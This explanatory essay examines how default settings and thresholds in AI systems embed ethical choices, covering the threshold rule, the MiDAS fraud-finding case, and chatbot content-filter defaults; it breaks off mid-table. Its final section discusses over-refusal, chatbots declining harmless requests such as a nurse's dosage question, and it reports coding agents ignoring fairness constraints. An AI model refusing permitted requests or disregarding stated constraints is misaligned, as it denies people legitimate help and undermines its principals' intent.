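# Ethical decisions hidden in the default settings of AI systems

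## What a default is and when setting one is an ethical decision

AI products reach their users with many default values already set. A spam filter moves a message to the junk folder if its score is above a set threshold. A chatbot has a number that controls how much its wording varies between answers, and a hospital warning system calls a nurse when a patient's risk reaches a set level. Someone at the provider (the organization that built the system) or the deployer (the organization that put it to use) chose each of these values. Many defaults affect only speed or memory, but some determine which people the system will wrongly block, overlook or keep waiting. Choosing one of those is an ethical decision, even if the engineer who set it considered it routine configuration.

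A *setting*, or parameter, is a value that changes how a system behaves and that someone can alter without redesigning it. The chatbot's number, which engineers call the temperature, is an example. A *default* is the value a setting has when nobody changes it. If a phone's photo app groups pictures by the faces in them from the first day until the owner turns this off, face grouping is on by default. The phone's owner can change that default, but companies often serve commercial language models at a hidden temperature that users cannot set, as Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues note in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026).

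A *threshold* is the score at which a system switches from one action to another. With a threshold of 0.90, the spam filter delivers a message that scores 0.89 and junks one that scores 0.90. Such a system can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* (false positive) is a response to a danger or match that is not there, such as sending a job offer to the junk folder. A *miss* (false negative) is a failure to respond to one that is there, such as letting a phishing email into the inbox.

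A *tie-breaker* is the rule that orders items whose scores are equal or too close to tell apart. A restaurant app that gives two places the same score still has to list one above the other, and if it lists them alphabetically, a restaurant called Zafferano loses almost every tie. Thresholds need tie-breakers too. Yamin and colleagues write their rule for acting with "greater than or equal to", so a case exactly on the threshold triggers the action. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), uses "greater than", so the same case triggers nothing. Scores often come in coarse steps, which makes exact ties more likely. When Yamin and colleagues asked small language models the same question twice and requested a bare answer, about half of the pairs of probabilities were identical.

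### Do people keep the defaults they get?

A default matters more when more people keep it. Home routers make it unusually easy to count how many people do, because a wireless router transmits information about itself to anyone in range. Rajiv Shah and Christian Sandvig listed the factory settings for particular brands and models, then looked for those settings in two datasets. One was WifiMaps.com, an online database with four years of records on 400,000 routers. The other was their own survey of 1,996 routers in parts of three Chicago census tracts, which they picked for contrast in income and education.

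On the most popular brand, only half of the users had changed any settings. When the manufacturer set a value, 96 to 99 percent of users ended up with it. Only 28 to 57 percent made a change that the manufacturer left to them, despite advice in manuals and news reports to do so. Shah and Sandvig also saw signs that people in poorer and less educated areas changed defaults less often, but they did not consider those data conclusive.

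More recent surveys support this, though their methods are weaker. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 392 people, mostly in China, and estimated that 91 percent of their routers ran on default settings. The study recruited participants through personal contacts and relied on self-reports. *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025) reports a survey of 3,242 broadband users by the comparison site Broadband Genie, in which 47 percent had never changed their router's defaults and 81 percent still had the original administrator password. The 91 and 47 percent figures probably differ because the surveys asked different questions, since someone who once renamed their network has changed a default but may have kept all the others. In the Broadband Genie survey, 73 percent didn't know that any change was needed, so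 it would be a mistake to treat keeping a default as consent.

Defaults don't always hold, however. *When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the law professor Lauren Willis, examines one that failed. It begins with retirement saving, where automatically enrolling new staff raised participation above 85 percent in one study, nearly double the earlier rate. US regulators hoped for the same effect when they changed the rules on overdrafts in 2010. Banks had been covering card payments that exceeded a customer's balance and charging a fee each time, $27 on average. About 14 percent of customers incurred more than 90 percent of these fees. Under the new default, a bank could charge the fee on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit payments only if the customer had agreed to it.

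The customers regulators most wanted to protect left the default fastest. At one large bank, 53 percent of those who used to overdraw ten or more times a year had left within months, compared with 21 percent of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times a year. Across all accounts at a group of large banks, only 15 percent had left by the end of 2010, though many of the customers who stayed presumably never overdrew anyway.

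Willis traces the failure to the banks, which earned a great deal from the fees. They mailed out stamped cards with a single box to tick, put the question on cash-machine screens, and called frequent overdrafters at home. Some blocked access to online banking until the customer clicked yes or no, which made leaving the default as easy as keeping it. In one survey, almost half of the people who left the default said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a nonexistent fee for declined card payments.

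From this Willis derives four conditions under which a protective default will fail: firms with a motive oppose it, those firms have access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty normally keep people in the default, but a firm that controls how the choice is presented can use both to get them to leave. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) describe a related effect, uninformed opt-out, in which people may leave a default without learning what it does because learning takes effort. In a later article on online tracking, *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), Willis predicts that defaults that allow tracking will be too sticky and defaults that forbid it too slippery, because firms favor tracking.

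A cautious default in an AI product protects few people if the product keeps asking users to switch it off, so anyone assessing the default needs to look at those requests and at which users have switched it off. People also disagree about what makes a default good and who is entitled to choose it.

### How much evidence is enough

A default value is not an ethical matter just because people keep it. The main argument that thresholds are an ethical matter comes from the philosophy of science and predates machine learning. Richard Rudner made it in 1953, and Heather Douglas gave it its best-known modern form in 2000. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and facts about the evidence can't settle that. Philosophers call this chance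 of error *inductive risk*.

The argument applies to software with little change. In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg recounts Gabbrielle Johnson's example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. A fairly high error rate is acceptable if the program only switches on an office light, but not if it keeps a self-driving car from hitting people, even though the images are the same. Justin Biddle finds such judgments at six stages of developing software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, from framing the problem and choosing the data to deciding how much of the system to disclose.

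Sometimes both errors affect the same person. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) discusses a program that looks for diseased cells in medical images. If it is tuned to avoid misses, some healthy patients will have unnecessary surgery, with its side effects, so that setting is not as obviously right as it seems.

On the usual reading, Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. A developer can likewise say that the model only outputs a probability, such as 0.3, and that the customer decides what to do with it. This works for a forecast that a person reads and thinks about, but not for a spam filter, which has to put each message somewhere. Reporting only a probability leaves someone else to set the threshold, and if nobody sets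 it deliberately, the software will use whatever value it came with.

### The threshold rule

For a choice between two actions, decision theory gives the exact threshold as a function of the losses from each kind of error. Suppose a system estimates a probability *p* that a danger is real, and that *p* is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 20 percent of the cases it rates at 20 percent turn out to be real. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, and assume that a correct action causes no loss.

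If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper course when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and so the system should act when

***p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)**

The threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss, so only the ratio between the two harms matters. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01.

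In an invented example, a thousand patients each have a calibrated 5 percent probability of a dangerous infection, so about 50 of them have it. With a threshold of 0.5, the system raises no alarms and misses all 50. With a threshold of 0.01, it raises an alarm for everyone, and 950 of the alarms are false. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 99, the first threshold causes 4,950 units of harm and the second causes 950. If the two errors count equally, the totals are 50 and 950. The better threshold therefore depends on how the errors are weighted, even though the patients and the model are the same.

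A threshold of 0.5 is the usual choice when nobody has considered how much harm each kind of error does. Dominitz and Manski describe it as a convention without a clear principle behind it. They find it well motivated if the two errors cause equal losses and the prediction model is correctly specified, but generally unjustified otherwise. Training settings involve similar assumptions. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) gives the example of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, whose "class_weight" setting gives errors on every class the same weight unless the programmer changes it. The paper argues that leaving the setting alone is itself a judgment about which error is worse. The library also offers a "balanced" mode, which gives rarer classes more weight. If 1 percent of cases are positive, that mode treats an error on a positive case as 99 times as serious as an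 error on a negative one, even though the rarity of a class is a poor guide to how much harm those errors do.

Even people who weigh the harms of each kind of error can choose very different thresholds. Doctors use the ADNEX model, which estimates whether a tumor is malignant, to help decide on advanced surgery. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5 to 40 percent. At 5 percent, a doctor accepts up to 19 needless operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed; at 40 percent, up to three for every two. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to whether a donated kidney should be offered in the normal order or routed outside it. Its main results treat wrongly taking a kidney out of the order as half as bad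 as wrongly keeping it in, which gives a threshold of two thirds. It also tests ratios from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 91 percent down to 10 percent.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse one error must be than the other to justify a given threshold. Dominitz and Manski discuss US guidance on healthy women at risk of breast cancer, which recommends some form of preventive treatment when the predicted five-year risk is above 0.017. Under the rule, that threshold is justified if failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. They found no explanation of the threshold in the documentation, and think it curious that the threshold doesn't vary with age or other illnesses, which could change the harm from either error.

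| A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Threshold | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Kidney allocation, main results |
| 1 | 0.50 | The usual software convention |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | ADNEX, highest threshold from clinicians |
| 19 | 0.05 | ADNEX, lowest threshold from clinicians |
| about 58 | 0.017 | Preventive treatment for breast cancer |
| 99 | 0.01 | The invented infection example |

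The formula needs both costs, and Yamin and colleagues tested what small language models do when one or both are missing. In one case, the model must choose whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 0.091. Half of the test items replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how long the intervention takes. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the right answer is to name what is missing and decline to decide. When asked for a direct answer, the six models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Further training raised this to at least 93 percent for five of the six. These are small models, and Yamin and colleagues describe the largest ones as fairly coherent decision-makers. Still, a deployer who asks a small model to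 "flag risky cases" without saying what the errors cost will probably get a threshold that nobody chose.

If the probabilities are badly calibrated, the rule gives the wrong threshold even when the harm of each error is weighted correctly. It also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, so 99 people who each suffer one false alarm count as much as one person who suffers the miss. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) raises a harder problem with the detention of defendants. Locking up someone who would have done nothing harms that person and arguably violates a right, and how to weigh a risk of harm against a risk of violating rights is an open question in moral theory. Someone who refuses to trade one against the other can reject the formula, but still has to choose a threshold.

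### An objection: some of these arguments go too fast

Johnson comes close to arguing that every choice in machine learning is a moral one. Data never fully determine a general conclusion, so every learning algorithm needs assumptions to reach one. Engineers may defend those assumptions on grounds such as accuracy or simplicity, but in Johnson's view that defense eventually rests on social and political values.

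Sterkenburg objects that the need for assumptions doesn't show that the assumptions are moral. His main example is a program from 1989 that read handwritten digits. Its designers chose a network structure that detects the same small features everywhere in an image, because a feature detector that is useful in one place is likely to be useful in another. That is a belief about images, and they acted on it to get the digits right. Following Zina Ward, Sterkenburg also sets aside the sense of "value-laden" that means only that a choice has human causes and effects, because it fits nearly everything and tells us little.

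He concedes, though, that the designers of the digit reader also had to choose how to measure error and what starting values to give the network. Accuracy alone did not determine either choice; convenience and the amount of computing required also played a part. He allows that social and ethical considerations plausibly affect even the design of the learning algorithm, because choices made throughout development interact. Nor does he reject the argument from inductive risk, which he notes philosophers generally consider the strongest of the group. His argument concerns the step in which a program learns from data. Someone sets a threshold afterwards, when deciding what to do with the output, and it is much harder to deny that this involves a value judgment.

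### A test for implicit ethical decisions

An *implicit ethical decision* is a setting that shifts harm or benefit between people, and that somebody fixed without anyone responsible weighing and recording that effect. For example, if a bank's fraud filter blocks card payments at a score of 0.5, that threshold would be one if nobody responsible had weighed and recorded how it shifts harm or benefit between customers.

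1. **Is the filter running at the value its makers intended?** If the team had agreed on 0.95 and a typing error put 0.5 into the live system, this is a bug. It may hurt a lot of people, but everyone involved already agrees on what the number should be, and the remedy is to restore it. If managers discover the error and leave it in place, they have made a choice, and the other two questions apply.

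2. **Would a different plausible value move harm or benefit from some people to others?** The number of payments the filter processes in one batch changes the computing bill and, within reason, nothing else. That is a technical choice. The threshold is different: lower it and more honest customers get stuck at the till, raise it and more people lose money to fraud. For doubtful cases there is a useful criterion from Kraemer and colleagues, which *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms* cites. Imagine two engineers who agree on all the facts but disagree about how bad a blocked payment is. If that disagreement gives them a reason to pick different values, the setting carries a value judgment.

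3. **Did someone responsible weigh that effect and write it down?** If the bank's risk committee compared blocked customers with defrauded ones, settled on 0.5 and recorded why, the decision is deliberate. A critic may think it callous, and can then attack the costs the committee assumed. If the number is 0.5 because the software came that way, it is an implicit ethical decision. Values inherited from a software library will usually fail here, since the library's authors had no means of knowing what a blocked payment costs this bank's customers.

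The test concerns how a value came about, so a value that fails it may still be a good one. The test can also be hard for outsiders to apply. The panel behind the 0.017 threshold for breast cancer may have debated the harms of both errors at length. But if the documentation doesn't explain the threshold, a doctor or patient can't tell whether anyone examined it, and has no stated estimate of the harms to dispute.

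## How to find the value judgments in a product's settings

The test for an implicit ethical decision only works on a setting that somebody has already picked out. A product may have hundreds of settings spread over several systems, which is too many to test. A team can narrow them down in five steps: list the settings, screen them, run sensitivity tests on the ones that pass the screen, trace where their values came from, and rank them.

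An invented example can illustrate each step. A city's housing-benefit office uses a chatbot to check claims. When a detail in a claim doesn't match the office's records, the chatbot sends the claimant a question. If the claimant doesn't reply within 14 days, the chatbot closes the case and the payments stop.

### Step 1: list the settings

Some settings are easy to find in *configuration files*, which hold values that a program reads when it starts, and *feature flags*, which turn a function on or off for some or all users. A product that uses a language model also has a *system prompt*, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. A list of the settings should also include the weights used to reward a system in training or order its results, and any values that came with a supplier's software.

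Other choices don't look like settings. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) mentions analysts who put incomes on a logarithmic scale because it is common practice, without considering an alternative. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) adds that developers often make such choices ad hoc and may not notice they are making them.

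The format of a model's answer is easy to overlook too. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four language models assessed 210 résumés for 14 jobs in six answer formats. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail. When the models compared candidates, the order in which the candidates appeared affected the result. An engineer who chooses "pass or fail" because it is easier to store may therefore make it harder for a better-qualified applicant to stand out.

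It is also easy to forget what the system does when it receives no input, because a field is blank, another program takes too long, or a person doesn't reply. The program does something with a blank field even if the programmer never thought about blank fields. The list should therefore include an entry for every point at which the system waits for input. For the chatbot, these entries include how many days it waits for a reply, what happens when they run out, and when the count starts. The office discovers that the count starts when the chatbot sends the question, even if the question goes by post.

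### Step 2: screen each setting

A reviewer can ask four questions about each setting. Who is worse off if it goes up? Who is worse off if it goes down? Can those people tell? Can they object? For a switch, "on" and "off" replace "up" and "down".

Changing the number of messages the chatbot processes in one batch would harm nobody, so that setting needs no further review. The chatbot currently sends no reminders, and sending one would annoy a few people at most, so the office can add it. The 14-day period is harder to decide, because a longer one means spending more public money on people who are no longer entitled to the benefit, while a shorter one means more people who are entitled to it lose their rent money because they were in the hospital or had moved. They may not find out for weeks, because the notice of closure goes to the same place as the question they missed, and their only way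 to object is to apply again.

Organizations often learn about a bad setting from complaints. An auditor will probably notice the overpayments, but a claimant who never saw the question can't complain about the deadline. A setting needs testing, even if nobody has complained, when the people it harms can't tell what happened.

### Step 3: run a sensitivity test

A *sensitivity test* changes one setting over a plausible range, reruns the system and measures who gains and who loses. Suppose the chatbot questions 1,000 claimants, of whom 800 are entitled to the benefit and 200 are not. Among the entitled claimants, 600 receive messages in an app and 200 by post. Those who are not entitled never reply, and each costs the office $100 a week until the case closes.

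| Days allowed | App users wrongly cut off (of 600) | Post users wrongly cut off (of 200) | Paid to people not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 | 140 | $20,000 |
| 14 | 36 | 60 | $40,000 |
| 28 | 24 | 16 | $80,000 |

With a 14-day deadline, the chatbot wrongly cuts off 6 percent of entitled app users and 30 percent of entitled post users. Extending the deadline to 28 days would spare 56 people and cost another $40,000, or about $714 per person spared. If those are the only two options, keeping 14 days implies that wrongly stopping someone's rent money does less than $714 worth of harm. The office could also have the chatbot pass unanswered cases to staff after 14 days. The chatbot would then cut nobody off by itself, but staff would have 296 cases to read.

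The office can't get the 28-day figures from its existing records. It has always closed unanswered cases on day 14, so it doesn't know who would have replied on day 20. To find out, it would have to leave a random sample of cases open for longer.

Tests of language models need to use the same cases for every value of the setting. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models to look for racial bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. In one check on hiring, rewording the instructions seemed to turn a slight advantage for applicants with Black names into a disadvantage of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black names had been on weaker applications. When the applications were the same, the effect of the wording was only about 0.01 points.

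The other precaution is to repeat identical requests and measure how much the answers vary. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on about 200 stereotype statements. On average, 10.5 percent of the choices were unstable across three wordings of the same question, compared with 6.3 percent across three identical requests. A tester who ran only the reworded versions would therefore have overestimated the effect of wording.

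### Changing many settings at once

A sensitivity test changes one setting at a time, while a *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology, tests every combination of several settings. Simson and colleagues applied it to a program that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, such as whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, whether to sort incomes into bands and where to put the final cutoff. Each decision had two to five options, which produced 61,440 versions of the program.

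They scored each version on a fairness measure called the *equalized odds difference*. It compares racial groups on two rates: the share of insured people the program correctly identifies, and the share of uninsured people it wrongly marks as insured. The score is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate. If the program identifies 90 percent of insured people in one group and 60 percent in another, and every other gap is smaller, the score is 0.3. The 61,440 scores ranged from 0, which means equal rates, to 1, the worst possible.

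The scores correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19), so a team can often make a program fairer without making it much less accurate. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) supports this conclusion. It compared models on disparate impact, a measure of how unequally their decisions affect different groups. For a given type of model and dataset, disparate impact often varied by about 20 percent, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent.

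The range from 0 to 1 probably overstates how much the design decisions matter. The measure takes the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group makes up about 0.01 percent of the data, so a few people can change the score a lot. A score of 0 isn't always a good result, since a useless program that gives everyone the same answer also gets 0.

How the team measures fairness matters at least as much. Simson and colleagues evaluated every version of the program in 28 ways, for example by comparing all groups separately or by combining all minorities into one group. For 94.5 percent of the versions, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. A company could present an unfair product as fair by reporting only the best score, which the researchers call "fairness hacking".

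A follow-up study, *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025), combined 16,352 models with 48 ways of evaluating them. The 784,896 scores again ranged from 0 to 1, but much of the spread disappeared when all models were evaluated the same way. A team should therefore choose its evaluation method before it runs the test. That choice also involves a value judgment. In the same study, 517 members of the public chose between two definitions of fairness and split almost evenly.

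A random 1 percent of the first study's versions, about 600, was enough to identify the most important decisions, so running thousands may be unnecessary. The sample was much worse for ranking the minor decisions.

### Step 4: trace who set the value, and why

The software's version history usually shows who changed a value and when. The reason is harder to find, and may require reading old emails and contracts or asking the person who made the change. In the example, the 14 days came from the supplier's template for online shops, where closing an inactive support request does the customer almost no harm. Nobody at the benefit office approved the number for housing payments, so it is an implicit ethical decision. Tracing a value also shows whether the office can change it itself or has to ask the supplier, and the office can put the findings in a decision record.

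### Step 5: rank the results

The team then ranks the settings by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. Losing rent money is severe, and at 14 days it happens to 96 of the 800 entitled claimants. The office can reopen a case and pay the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction.

It is safer to start with the settings that could cause the most severe and least reversible harms, and order those by reach. Multiplying scores for each factor can rank a small annoyance that affects a million people above 96 lost homes.

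### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment system had deadlines much like the chatbot's, but with far harsher consequences. In 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Justia's summary of an appeals court ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted the software to decide as much of the claims process as possible. MiDAS followed *logic trees*, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, rather than learning from data.

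In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. If an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used the post. If they missed the deadline, the agency treated them as having intentionally misled it, although MiDAS had no means of determining intent. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If they didn't pay, it took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

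Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in 2014, and she says she was unaware of it. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires went to an address where she no longer lived. She later conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly, but said it was a mistake. When a questionnaire goes unanswered, the agency can't tell from that alone whether the person committed fraud, made a mistake or moved.

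According to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, a full review found that 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. The often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 such cases, according to an Associated Press report in the AI Incident Database. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those findings were wrong. One likely reason is that staff applied the same logic trees, including the rule about silence.

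The no-reply rule didn't cause all of these errors. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (Government Technology) describes records that point to a failure in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. A claimants' lawyer told Michigan Public (2015) that when an employer and a claimant gave different answers, the system by default treated any fraud as the claimant's. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that conflicting information could also stop payments.

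Applying the screening questions would have shown that the no-reply rule was dangerous. The questionnaire did not tell people that failing to answer would lead to a finding of fraud. They had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Wrong findings brought in money, so the agency's accounts showed no sign of a problem either. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public (2016).

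The rule can be traced to the agency. The software company, FAST Enterprises, wrote the code, but agency witnesses testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended having an examiner review the system's decisions and making clear on the form that an answer was required. The agency didn't follow that advice.

MiDAS would rank near the top of any list ordered by how many people a system affects and how hard its harm is to reverse. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The settlement repaid more than the agency had wrongly claimed, but a refund can't undo a bankruptcy. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies.

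### What gets engineers to raise values

CSG reported that some of the agency's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive for claimants, and advised the agency to reverse that culture. A search for value judgments depends on staff like these voicing their moral doubts, and on someone treating those doubts as information about the product.

Katie Shilton, who studies ethics in technology design, did fieldwork in a university laboratory where engineers were building phone apps that collected data about users' movements and habits. In *Values Levers* (2013), she gave that name to ordinary work practices that led the engineers to discuss values as part of the design, such as testing the apps on themselves, working with people from other disciplines and meeting the requirements of an ethics review board. The benefit office could test its system on its own developers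 by enrolling them as claimants and letting them miss a message. Shilton's evidence comes from a university, though, and a company with a launch date may leave less time for these discussions.

Where the prompt appears also seems to matter. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 cards that connect values with possible harms. The cards were first on a separate website, and the 30 designers who tried it valued the content but said the site was too far from their everyday work. The team then moved the cards into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and studied 12 designers using them. Placing conflicting values side by side led designers to confront tensions they might otherwise have explained away.

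This evidence covers what designers said and did with early ideas, so we can't use it to judge whether any finished product became less harmful. Still, a team can easily apply the lesson about location to settings by putting the screening questions in the form that engineers already fill in to change a setting.

Raising a conflict doesn't settle it. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice hard when the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better, but they differ in kind and the choice between them may matter a great deal. They argue that no numerical threshold can resolve such a choice by itself, and that developers need channels through which affected people can dissent during design, training and deployment. In the chatbot example, the office knows that sparing one more person would cost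 $714, but it still has to decide whether to pay.

Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether such channels work. Having people who disagree may not be enough. In the MiDAS case, the agency had reluctant staff and consultants who advised caution, but it kept the rule.

### Where the search fails

The search will miss any setting that nobody lists. Unlisted settings may become more common as AI agents build more of the software. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, had two such agents build programs to detect skin cancer. The programs varied widely and were consistently less accurate and less fair across skin tones than programs designed by people, even though the prompts asked for fairness. Someone who asks an agent for a finished program may never see the design choices it made.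 One remedy is to start with a person the system has harmed and ask which setting would have had to be different to prevent the harm.

Screening settings one at a time can also discard a setting that matters only in combination with another. In the insurance study, how the data was split into training and test sets, which most engineers would consider routine, had the most influence, explaining 37.5 percent of the variation in fairness scores. The cutoff explained only 8 percent by itself, but its interaction with the data split explained another 31 percent. Marking only the lowest-scoring 10 percent of people as uninsured gave the least fair results with one way of splitting the data and the fairest on average with all the others, so a team that had screened out the data split would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the cutoff.

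Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 on-off switches have more than a million. One compromise is to test a random sample of combinations and include some settings that the initial screening rejected.

Value judgments are hardest to find when there is no setting to inspect. A language model that assesses job applicants gives some weight to each qualification, but that weight comes from training and doesn't appear in any configuration file. Researchers can estimate it by testing how the model responds to different applicants. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes one method, which is to create artificial freelancer profiles, vary details such as skills and daily rates independently, and see how the model's assessments change. Asking the model to explain its decisions is less reliable. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often don't match the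 justifications they give.

Changing suppliers may not remove a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring decisions by models from ten providers and found a shared bias. If many employers used such models, between 12.2 and 21.7 percent of applicants, depending on their demographic group, would be rejected by every firm they applied to. An employer that finds a bias like this can't lower it the way it would lower a threshold, but it can change what it asks the model to assess and whether the model's answer alone is enough to reject someone.

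## Setting the threshold for refusing or answering a request

Everyone who offers a chatbot has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the chatbot refuses it. If the threshold is too low, the chatbot refuses harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, which is called *over-refusal*. If it is too high, the chatbot helps people do harm. The threshold depends partly on settings that deployers can read and change, but also on the model's training.

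### Where a refusal comes from

Providers first train the model to decline certain requests, guided by written principles such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A deployer can find out which requests the model will decline only by testing it. Many providers then add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both defenses for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, and a later check of past conversations for patterns of misuse. Cloud services also offer filters with adjustable levels.

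A refusal can come from a filter or from the model, and loosening the wrong one does nothing. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, describes a medical appointment booking service that kept getting apologies from the model, even though the filters for violence and self-harm were at their loosest. The model was probably refusing. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that, in Google's own products, filters stop harmful output but don't directly influence how the model behaves. The form of a refusal helps identify its source. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a developer whose request is stopped by a filter in the Gemini API, the interface to Google's models, receives an error code. A model that refuses, by contrast, usually writes a polite sentence.

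### The filter levels that deployers inherit

Microsoft and Google have chosen very different defaults. Microsoft's Azure cloud service rates violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. As of February 2025, it blocked content rated medium or high by default in prompts and answers, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. An answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, indicates that in May 2026 most customers still needed special approval to switch off the default filter.

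Google started with a similar default and then dropped it. In July 2024, Google set the Gemini API to "Block some" in every category, which blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By November 2025, it had changed the default to "Block none" for its newer stable models, with separate rules for content about elections and civic life. The default is now "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later.

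| Service and date of documentation | Default filter | What the levels measure |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, February 2025 | Blocks medium and high | Severity |
| Gemini API, July 2024 | Blocks medium and high | Probability |
| Gemini API, November 2025 | Blocks nothing on newer stable models, medium and high on others | Probability |
| Gemini API, October 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Probability |
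| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | Probability and severity |

"Medium" on Azure describes how bad the content is, while on the Gemini API it describes how likely the content is to be unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but the second sentence describes a worse injury. The threshold rule depends on both probability and harm, so a filter that measures only one leaves the deployer to account for the other.

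When deployers who had never touched the setting replaced an older model with Gemini 2.5, Google's change meant that their adjustable filter went from blocking medium-probability content to blocking nothing. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms still covered by protections that deployers cannot switch off.

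Google justifies the new default by citing the model's "inherent safety", but gives no error rates to support that claim. The newer models may well refuse most of what the old filter caught, in which case users would notice little difference. Even so, the change moved a value judgment from a filter level that deployers can look up into the model's training, where they can't inspect it.

It also made the judgment harder to check. On Google Cloud, "Off" returns no safety scores, so a deployer has to change the default to a level that returns them before it can test what a stricter level would have blocked. Google's documentation can also mislead deployers. In July 2026, the page that listed "Off" as the default for newer models still labeled medium blocking "(default)" in its instructions for sending a request.

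### Why strict filters mostly stop harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter refuses mostly harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict filter stops 95 of those and refuses 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. A loose filter stops 80 and refuses 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 1,000. The strict filter therefore refuses about 9,000 more harmless requests to stop 15 more harmful ones, or about 600 for each.

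More than 99 percent of the strict filter's refusals are false alarms, as are about 93 percent of the loose filter's. These rates don't show that either filter is badly set, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The table counts a wrongly refused request as one unit of harm and gives the total harm from each filter.

| Harm from one miss | No filter | Loose filter | Strict filter |
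|---|---|---|---|
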